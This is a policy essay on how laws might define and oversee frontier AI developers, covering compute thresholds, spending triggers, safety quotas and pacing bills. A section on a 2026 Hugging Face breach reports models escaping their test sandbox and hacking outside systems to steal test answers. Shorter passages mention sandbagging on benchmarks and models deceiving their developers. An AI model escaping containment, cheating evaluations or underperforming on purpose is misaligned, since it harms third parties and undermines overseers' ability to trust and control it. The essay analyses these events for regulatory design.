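Evaluations tend to understate what a model can do, because other people may try harder than the evaluators did. If a model breaks into a test system in 5 percent of attempts, an attacker who could make fifty independent attempts would have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. People may also improve the model after the test with fine-tuning, better tools and similar enhancements that the evaluators didn't have. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as training it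 with five to twenty times more compute would.

A high score is much better evidence about a model's capabilities than a low score. Completing the dangerous task largely settles whether the model can do it, but if the model fails, the regulator has to ask how hard the evaluators tried.

A law could use a capability trigger to govern training only if developers could predict what a model would be able to do. They can forecast fairly well how much a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at forecasting particular skills. One reason is that many tasks have several steps, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete a ten-step task about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will complete the task about 60 percent of the time. Gradual improvement therefore looks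 like a sudden jump to anyone who measures only completed tasks.

A developer could get some warning by testing partly trained versions of a model. But by the time a test shows that the model can do something dangerous, the developer already has weights worth stealing. Rules about securing the weights during training therefore have to be based on something the developer knew before that test.

A capability trigger can give developers a reason not to test for dangerous capabilities. If burdensome duties begin once tests show that a model can help make a weapon, a company can avoid them by not running those tests, and may avoid them by choosing an easy test or stopping after a few attempts. Heim and Koessler raise the risk that a company could even train its model to do badly on one well-known benchmark while leaving the underlying ability largely intact. Careful companies would then face more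 regulation than careless ones with equally dangerous models.

American chemical law had a similar flaw. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency generally needed some evidence that a chemical might be harmful, or that people were widely exposed to it, before it could make a company test the chemical. Often that was the evidence the tests would have provided. Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests in 2016.

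For AI, the obvious remedy is to require the tests whether or not anyone suspects a problem, and to have outsiders run or check them. A law could also cover models whose abilities the developer should reasonably have discovered, even if it didn't. But the law would still have to specify which companies must test their models, and it can't base that on the test results, so it would need a simpler threshold that a company can apply before testing.

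### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use training compute to decide which companies must notify the regulator, protect their weights and evaluate their models. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. It predicts a model's training error, which predicts its capabilities, which predict the risk, and each link is imperfect. But compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the code or the data. The evaluation results would then determine which safeguards a model needs and whether the developer can drop any of its initial precautions.

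Their principle is that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties. A mistaken ban could keep a useful model off the market, whereas mistakenly requiring a notification and some tests wastes a little of a rich company's money. On this view, a law should not make a release licence depend entirely on a compute total, but an office could sensibly use the same total to choose which models to examine.

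Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Her main evidence was that small models kept overtaking much larger ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number. Some harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, appear in models far below either threshold.

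Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked what the thresholds were for. The American order mostly required reports, and the EU lets a company argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Their argument is stronger than Hooker's when thresholds are used as filters. Many of Hooker's comparisons set an older large model against a newer small one. These show that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but not that compute was useless for finding the leading models of a given year. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in the AI policy newsletter *Transformer*, made the same case, arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

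A compute threshold was easier to defend as a first filter before o1 and R1. If the filter catches harmless models, closer testing will clear them, but nobody will test the dangerous models it misses. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, Dean Ball thought a compute threshold was good enough to get four well-known companies talking to the government, but doubted it would work for any law that imposed real costs. He also worried that training runs spread across many sites would complicate thresholds further.

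Using several criteria reduces the number of dangerous models a law misses. When EU officials decide whether to designate a model below the compute threshold, they consider its parameters, data, benchmark scores and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can also alert them to a model that these measures missed. Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because specialized biology tools need far less compute than general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler were unsure about this approach because such tools depend more on data quality and a low threshold could cover a great many laboratories.

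Hooker proposed replacing compute with an index of several measures and setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. The threshold would then move without officials having to act. But a developer planning a training run could not be sure whether the law would cover its model, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

### Moving the line

A fixed compute threshold becomes too high to catch some capable models and too low to exclude some that officials already understand well. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, while cheaper chips and growing budgets push more models over the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP and 81 will have exceeded 10^26.

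A training-compute threshold has to fall over time if it is meant to catch every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, but rise if it is meant to give officials an early look at the newest models. Erben and colleagues prefer to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models, and advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it twice a year. On Epoch's central projection, even that threshold would cover more than twenty models by the start of 2027.

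A law could also set the threshold automatically by formula, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but one company's enormous run could exempt its rivals' models overnight, even though they were as dangerous as before.

California's legislators tried two ways of accounting for technical change while drafting SB 1047. In May 2024, the bill also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so that developers could not avoid the law by training more efficiently. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced that clause with one that limited coverage to models costing more than $100 million to train. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*,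 the first version guarded against covering too few models in the future, and the second against covering too many.

Congress could let an agency make such adjustments, but agencies usually have to publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them before adopting it. This can take several months to several years, and White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, if an agency took two years to change its threshold, the largest training runs would be about 25 times bigger by the time it finished. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

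The courts have also made updating a legal definition riskier. Judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute until 2024, when the Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The LawAI paper illustrates the effect with a dispute over the phrase "small electric motor". In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that the phrase covered motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, and in 2011 a court deferred to the department. Today judges would decide for themselves what "small" meant, unless Congress had clearly given the department that job. An agency that had to interpret "frontier model" without explicit authority would face the same kind of lawsuit, and might delay acting for fear of it.

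Congress can avoid much of this by stating plainly that the agency may define the term and revise the definition. It also has to decide how much the agency may change. Permission to adjust only the FLOP threshold would be easy to defend in court, but it would not let officials switch to a different measure if inference or teams of models came to matter more than training. Very broad permission would allow that, but opponents could argue that Congress should have made such an economically important decision itself.

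In the 1990s the United States controlled exports of supercomputers based on how many million theoretical operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls did little.

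## Why regulate the developer instead of the model?

A law that covers companies does not need to define a dangerous model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal, which builds on this advantage, a legislature would identify the few companies that spend the most on advanced AI, then regulate how they train, test, secure and use everything they build.

### The argument for covering companies

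Companies change more slowly than models. Newer systems have overtaken the frontier models of early 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic are still among the leading developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore expect a regulatory trigger based on the company to need fewer updates. They also think legislators without technical training will find it easier to follow what companies spend than how they train their models.

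A law that is triggered by facts about the company can also take effect before anyone knows what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main job of regulation, at least for now, is to help the government and the public find out how serious the risks are. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would take effect too late to do that.

Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than its models, and could arise even if those models passed every test. A developer might guard a powerful training algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent theft and sabotage.

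Other risks come from using several systems together. Suppose a company's best model can carry out long projects on its own but has no access to unpublished data about making biological weapons, while a much weaker model has some. Evaluators who tested each model separately might clear both, but someone who connected them would have a capable agent with dangerous knowledge. If a developer uses a model with hidden bad tendencies to train its next model or monitor its security, the damage can also spread to systems that nobody thought to check.

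Any rule about models, like a release licence, has to specify which changes to a model trigger it. Requiring a report on every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule might leave out an important one. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this problem to get harder as AI does more AI research. A model above a compute threshold might design a more efficient architecture, which the company then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Lawmakers would need to decide whether the law covers the second model because the first designed its architecture.

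Under their alternative, a company would report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or offering to customers, and on how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or risk of severe harm, whether it called that decision a release, an update or a new training method.

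Someone still has to decide which capabilities are "major", and in practice the company will decide first. But disagreements about that are at least about danger, while disagreements about whether an update created a new model may have nothing to do with safety.

### A billion-dollar trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or organization that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered work means developing or training advanced models on large, varied datasets, with the express or foreseeable aim of making them good at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The models' adaptability or reasoning would have to be at least comparable to a typical person's.

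Because the test includes planned spending, the duties can begin before a company starts a large training run. The definition of covered work excludes a bank that spends heavily on fraud-detection software. The text is only an illustration, and a legislature could choose a different amount, count only spending on compute, or require both high spending and a large model.

A spending test also has accounting problems. Researchers' salaries clearly count, but the sample text is unclear about whether a new data centre counts in the year the company builds it, or how to divide the cost of chips that both train models and serve customers. A company could also stop being covered while it still held dangerous models. If it spent $1.2 billion in 2026 and $600 million in each of the next two years, its duties would end at the start of 2028. A statute could fix this by keeping the duties for as long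 as the company stored or ran those models, but it still wouldn't cover developers that never spent $1 billion.

The trigger doesn't determine how strict the duties should be. The lightest version would make companies disclose their riskiest activities, such as training, safety testing and important internal uses of AI. A stricter law could require them to adopt plans for managing risk and to hire independent auditors before their most dangerous decisions. The strictest version Ball and Ramakrishnan describe resembles the supervision of nuclear plants, with a licence for each site, continuous inspections, security clearances for staff and formal training for operators. They don't choose among these options, partly because they may disagree with each other.

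A company could try to avoid the trigger by splitting into affiliates. Three affiliates that each spent $400 million would together spend $1.2 billion, but none would reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law has long dealt with this trick. Labour law can treat nominally separate firms as one employer if they share owners, managers and operations. Banking rules depend on who controls a bank, and a company that holds 25 percent of a class of the bank's voting shares automatically counts as controlling it. Courts can also hold owners responsible for abusing a company's separate legal identity. A sham split would be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

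Genuine partnerships are harder to deal with. A cloud company and an independent laboratory might each spend $600 million on the same model without either controlling the other. The statute could combine the spending of everyone who works on a model, but then officials would again have to decide what counts as the same model.

### Is an AI developer like a bank?

Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks and contrast both with drug companies. Once a drug company has shipped a pill, little that happens at the company can make that pill more dangerous. A bank's products depend on how the bank is run every day, so a failure in its processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A chatbot is more like the bank's product because its developer keeps running it, changing it and defending it against attacks, while an open-weight model is more like the pill.

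Borio, Claessens and Tarashev (2022), economists at the Bank for International Settlements, give a more exact test for finance in *Entity-based vs activity-based regulation*. They call a rule activity-based if it constrains one activity on its own, as a limit on the size of a mortgage relative to the value of the house does. A rule is entity-based if it constrains a combination of activities inside a firm. Minimum capital requirements are entity-based because they compare how a bank funds itself with the riskiness of what it has lent.

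Activity-based rules are better when the activity itself can go wrong and regulators can control it without looking at the rest of the firm, while entity-based rules are better when the danger comes from the failure of firms that combine activities. For example, a bank may lend money for thirty years while letting its depositors withdraw theirs at any time. If enough depositors want their money at once, the bank can collapse even though most of its loans are sound. Borio and colleagues define failure broadly, to include any disruption of a firm's work that could threaten financial stability.

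By this test, AI developers need both kinds of rule. Sabotage by an employee and the dangerous pairing of two models depend on how a company combines its staff, systems and models, much as the bank's collapse depends on combining loans with deposits. But a single product, such as a chatbot that helps a novice make a weapon, can cause harm even if its developer is well managed and secure. Testing and restricting that product deals with the danger more directly than regulating the developer.

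Supervising AI companies would also be harder than supervising banks. Bank supervisors make mistakes, but they can measure a bank's capital against its risks and tell when it falls below the minimum. Nobody has a comparable measure of how safely an AI company is run.

The two pairs of categories don't quite match, either. Borio and colleagues classify a rule by what it constrains, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan put most weight on whom it covers. Suppose a law applied only to companies that spend $1 billion a year, and required only that they test each model before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan would call its trigger entity-based, but by the financial definition the rule is closer to activity-based. The banking comparison therefore supports company-wide duties for some risks, but offers much less support for any particular way of choosing the companies.

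Large technology companies that offer payment services may be a better comparison for AI developers than banks are. Financial regulators mostly license these companies for particular lines of business, but Carstens, Claessens and colleagues (2021), in *Regulating big techs in finance*, saw scope for adding rules for the company as a whole. Borio and colleagues agree that rules for particular activities will generally be insufficient, because these companies provide so many services that one company's failure could have wide effects. They suggest that a technology company may need to put its financial business in a separate subsidiary, so that financial rules don't apply to its other businesses.

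Google could similarly put its frontier AI work in a subsidiary, so the rules would not cover its maps and email. Regulators would then have to make sure that weaknesses in the parent company, such as poor security on shared computer systems, did not endanger the subsidiary.

### Making companies write their own safety rules

A regulator that doesn't know how to run an AI company safely can require the company to work it out. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) contrast this approach with more familiar rules. A government could require a factory to install a certain filter, or limit how much pollution leaves the chimney. Under management-based regulation, the factory must study its own hazards and plan how to control them, and often must also carry out the plan and check the results.

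American meat plants write their own safety plans under rules that the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. Inspectors used to rely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which is a poor way to find bacteria. Now each plant charts its process and identifies the points where it can prevent or reduce contamination. It sets a limit for each point, monitors it and decides in advance how to respond if something goes wrong. The plan doesn't need approval, but inspectors can read it, check the plant's records and take their own samples.

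Coglianese and Lazer think this approach is most useful when the government can't easily measure the harm and when firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for a single technical rule. Frontier AI meets both conditions, since its worst possible harms have not happened and developers change their methods within months. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) similarly argues that regulators are better placed to judge an AI developer's safety practices than to prescribe them in detail. It also calls for close oversight, since developers' incentives may not match society's if other people bear much of the harm. Detailed rules might become better once adequate safety measures exist and officials know how to specify them.

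Forcing firms to act on what they find can discourage them from looking. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10 percent chance that a study will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so it will go ahead if the study costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the study will reveal a danger to the public, which the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix. The expected value becomes

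0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the firm does no study. As with capability triggers, the law therefore has to require the investigation itself, and regulators must be able to see enough of the evidence to check the company's conclusions. Otherwise the company may choose the cheapest plan it can defend.

Checking the conclusions takes expertise. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant it oversaw, but in 2002 congressional auditors found that the inspectors typically didn't know enough about bacteria to evaluate the plants' safety plans. Vague rules are also hard to enforce. Massachusetts, for example, asked factories for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. More detailed rules are easier to enforce, but they take away the flexibility that makes the approach attractive.

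### Does planning reduce harm?

The most relevant evidence comes from laws like the one in Massachusetts. In the early 1990s, fourteen states began requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 American manufacturing plants and compared those subject to planning laws with those that were not. Plants under the laws reduced the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more than the other plants did. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing how they made a product.

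Plants under the planning laws reduced toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere, according to related work by Bennear that Coglianese and Nash cite in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. Massachusetts didn't require factories to carry out their plans, but about 80 percent of those in one survey reported acting on at least some of what they had found.

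But the data came from the factories themselves. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) used the same federal inventory to study 7,157 plants between 1988 and 2003. The state programmes in the study mostly offered help, such as technical advice and grants, or imposed fees and penalties connected with reporting. After states adopted them, reported releases fell by about 12 percent on average. Yet penalties for failing to report reduced releases only for chemicals that officials could easily monitor, and fees were associated with higher reported releases. Bui suggests that the fees may have changed what plants reported more than what they released. AI regulators could face the same problem if they relied on developers' own accounts of their safety.

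Other studies found smaller benefits. Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 factories, some of which had adopted environmental management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at those factories reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at factories without such systems, but no significant difference on other measures. A voluntary federal programme for metal finishers had a limited effect at best, since many of the improvements came before it started. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based strategies can help but aren't reliable enough to be the main form of environmental protection. Without adequate incentives or a real change of attitude, some firms follow the procedures without seriously trying to improve.

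A factory that wastes less material may save money, but a developer may gain nothing from preventing an accident that would mainly hurt other people. Pollution is also easier to study than AI catastrophe. Factories release chemicals every year, so researchers can measure the amounts, while the worst AI accidents would be too rare to count. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in 2018 that it can be difficult to measure how rules on companies' general practices affect catastrophic risk. Regulators usually combine these rules with specific ones for known dangers.

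### The Hugging Face breach

Near misses and smaller accidents can provide some evidence before a catastrophe. A serious one occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

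A highly capable research model that OpenAI used only internally carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off certain safeguards so that a test would show the models' full abilities, but it had not intended them to attack another company. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

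Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. In May, its AI agents began communicating with one another in unexpected ways, and in early July they caused an outage. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have classified the July behaviour as unsafe.

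The models' behaviour was part of the cause, and OpenAI connects it with reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. But better management might have stopped the models, since the company had seen warning signs and already had guardrails that could detect the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) sets out remedies for both causes, with changes to security and monitoring as well as to how the company aligns its models.

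A release licence like the one in the MONITOR Act would not have prevented the breach, because it happened before any release of the research model. A licensing law might make such incidents more common, since it would require more tests of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. The law would therefore need rules on how developers and outside evaluators run those tests.

California's SB 53 covers OpenAI, but it's debatable whether a test counts as the extensive internal use that a safety framework must address. The reporting rules are also a poor fit. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and there were no reports of either. A model's deception of its developer to get around the developer's controls is also reportable if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Since OpenAI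 was testing hacking and not deception, the exception probably wouldn't apply, but a regulator would still have to show that the models had deceived the company.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is legally uncertain. The Act also deals mainly with models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI had not released the research model.

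Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would have avoided these arguments, because OpenAI spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Whether it would have prevented the breach depends on the duties attached to it. If OpenAI had only been required to file periodic reports, officials might not have learned about the events of May until after the attack. A duty to investigate whenever agents behaved unexpectedly, and to suspend the tests until the cause was fixed, would have been much more likely to prevent the breach. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could have helped Hugging Face recover its losses, and might have given OpenAI a stronger reason to act on the warnings.

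### A well-run company with a dangerous model

A company could do all of this and still release a dangerous model. Its tests might miss an ability that users later discover, or its managers might accept a risk that the public would not. If the law only requires a company to follow its own plan, the company may comply fully and still put other people in danger.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow a law that covers companies to include requirements for particular models. Financial regulation uses a similar combination, and Borio and colleagues note that limits on individual mortgages and capital requirements for whole banks can reinforce each other.

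The meat rules show how this might work. The Department of Agriculture requires each plant to manage its own hazards, but it also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* so that it can find out when a convincing plan isn't working. The tests wouldn't be enough by themselves, because inspectors can sample only a little of the meat and plants sometimes have to ship it before the results come back.

An AI regulator could supervise a company year-round and also test its models before release, blocking any that failed. The power to block a release would matter most for open-weight models, which even the best-run company can't recall once their weights are public.

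## Can governments steer a developer's compute, incentives and access to resources?

A government could affect a developer's speed and priorities, as well as how it manages risk, by telling the developer how to divide its computing power, changing what it stands to gain or lose by taking risks, or controlling its access to chips and data centres.

### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and about $2 billion to running models for customers. Most of the research and development spending went to experiments, basic research and models that OpenAI never released, rather than to the final training runs of released models.

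A limit on the size of training runs would therefore not affect most of a company's research compute. The proportions have probably changed since 2024 as the number of customers has grown, so a regulator would need current figures from the companies. The software that manages a large computing cluster records which team used which chips and for how long, but working out what each job was for is much harder.

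In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team doing this work, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) cited people who said that the team never got close to 20 percent and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

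Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the reserved compute would soon have been a small share of its total, because the promise covered only the compute it had secured by mid-2023. If a company with 100,000 chips reserved 20,000 of them, those would make up 2 percent of its total once it had a million.

Other proposals would reserve part of AI research budgets for safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, called for technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of those budgets on safety and ethical use. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act includes such a target. A company could meet one by hiring many safety researchers but giving them few chips.

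A law that required developers to use a percentage of their compute for safety would have to specify the base for that percentage. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 40 to serve customers and 60 for research. A 20 percent quota would be 20 units if the base is all compute, but 12 if the base is research compute. The 20 units would have to come out of research, so they would take up a third of the developer's research compute.

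If the law uses the research base, the developer could relabel 6 units of ordinary work, such as checking that a chatbot follows instructions, as "safety". It would then have to find only 6 more units, which halves the burden. The developer could also shrink the base. Companies often run models to generate training data, and if the developer recorded 10 units of that work as serving customers, its research total would fall to 50 units and its quota to 10.

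Some of the relabelling would be honest, because a lot of research serves both purposes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research and later helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

American health insurers already face a quota of this kind. They must spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums, depending on the market, on medical care and improving its quality, or pay customers a rebate. Federal examiners found that some insurers had counted costs such as office rent and marketing as quality improvement, and in 2022 the government tightened the definition. Regulators can at least check medical spending against bills, but an AI regulator would need staff who could examine a sample of the jobs on a cluster and tell what they were for.

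A quota would not slow a company that could buy more chips. The developer in the example could keep 60 units of ordinary research by expanding its total research compute to 75 units and giving 15 to safety. The quota would then work like a 25 percent tax on ordinary research compute. That might be worthwhile if safety researchers were short of chips, as Leike's team apparently was, but a government that wanted slower progress would need a different rule.

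### The SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and released the draft text on December 2. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks, report incidents and disclose more about their work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Violators would face civil penalties, and states could pass stronger laws.

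The draft's more unusual powers depend on a good deal of information from inside the companies.

| Provision | Who would act | What they would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators working inside the company | What the model can do, and when staff begin to rely on it |
| Bounds on capability growth or on development inputs | CAISI, which could make companies specify bounds and keep to them | A sound measure of capability, or a full account of compute and other inputs |
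| Required human oversight | CAISI | What work the models do without review |
| Power to block a dangerous model | The Secretary of Commerce | Whether the model meets government safety standards |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions | People it harms, through the courts | Which model acted, and what damage it did |

Evaluators who work inside a company could watch a model develop and talk to the people who trained it. OpenAI has already agreed to some form of this (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #197*). But these evaluators risk coming to see things as the company does. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York kept examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and a review it commissioned afterwards found them too deferential to the bankers.

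CAISI could make a company set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to its frontier models. An input bound might prevent a company from more than doubling its research compute in a year. The company can plan around such a limit, and officials can check compliance against chip purchases and electricity use. But the same compute produces better models as algorithms improve. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) therefore also considers monitoring data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation, although algorithmic innovation is harder to measure than compute.

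How much a compute bound slows progress depends on whether it covers experiments. In a model of research that economists have used since the 1990s, the rate at which algorithms improve is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the compute used for experiments, and k is a constant. A larger β means new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In the simplest case, β and λ both equal 1, so the improvement each year is proportional to experimental compute.

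Suppose both efficiency and experimental compute have been tripling every year, and a regulator freezes experimental compute. Efficiency keeps rising, but linearly instead of exponentially. After one year it is about 2.1 times its starting level instead of 3 times, and after three years about 4.3 times instead of 27. A bound that covered only final training runs would not slow efficiency this way, and might speed up the search for better algorithms if the company moved its spare chips to experiments. The calculation assumes that a shortage of chips, not ideas, limits research. If AI systems became so good at research that they needed fewer experiments, a compute bound would slow progress less.

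A bound on capability growth would cover gains from better algorithms as well as bigger clusters, but a developer finds out how capable a model is only by training it. If the model exceeded the bound, CAISI would have to make the company wait before using it, and meanwhile keep the weights safe. CAISI would also need a way to measure growth. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and has published its own perplexity figures. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The figures describe base models, before the training that teaches a model to reason, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its finished models became much more capable.

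CAISI could also require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "meaningful". An engineer who has to approve 500 changes in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. A better rule might require reviewers to understand a sample of the changes in detail, and have government evaluators plant a few bad ones to see whether the reviewers notice.

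If training compute for frontier models keeps growing about fivefold a year, the largest training runs will use about eleven times as much compute by the end of the draft's 18-month delay, when most of its measures take effect.

### Pacing the Frontier

"Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on July 28, 2026, showed support within the AI industry for limiting the pace of development. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but were not asking for an immediate slowdown. Willison later counted 1,324 employees of frontier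 companies among the signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

Critics accused the signatories of trying to shape regulation to suit their employers and of being naive about China, and asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) said all these criticisms had merit. O'Callahan wrote in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he had signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who had signed was sincere. Even if the signatories were sincere, a particular rule could still protect the companies from competition, depending on whom it covers and what it costs them.

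Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to the statement. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, the bill would have CAISI track how well AI systems can develop their successors and require federal tests before deployment to measure that ability directly. Federal evaluators could also ask companies for internal figures, such as an estimate of how much development work their models complete without human review.

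The bill would give CAISI no power to slow developers down. It ties the request for internal figures to testing agreements between the government and companies, so a developer without an agreement might not have to provide any. The figures would still be useful, because officials can't set a sensible limit on automated research without knowing how much of it companies do. Companies would produce the figures by their own methods, but the bill would let evaluators ask about those methods.

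Some companies have begun to limit themselves. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a promise from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants to stop each new model from immediately improving the next one, and to give people time to study it. Two weeks is a short time, and the company can keep using its previous model for this research, so it loses only the new model's advantage over the old one during the delay. The promise also depends on knowing when training has ended, which would be unclear for a model that never stopped learning.

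On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people, with limits that could rise as safety methods improve. Reece points out that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far it gets ahead of us. A regulator could apply a speed limit at any level of ability, but a ceiling has no effect until a model reaches it, and then the company must stop.

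### Why the companies can't simply agree

Every company might prefer that they all slow down, yet none does, because a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. An agreement would solve that problem if each company could verify that the others were complying. According to DigiconAsia's *Should the world slow down frontier AI-rivalry amid unpredictable risks?* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic have said that coordination would be difficult and verification harder than in traditional arms control. Missile silos are visible in satellite photographs, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

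American companies that agree with competitors to hold back a product also clearly risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Good intentions may not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

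On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

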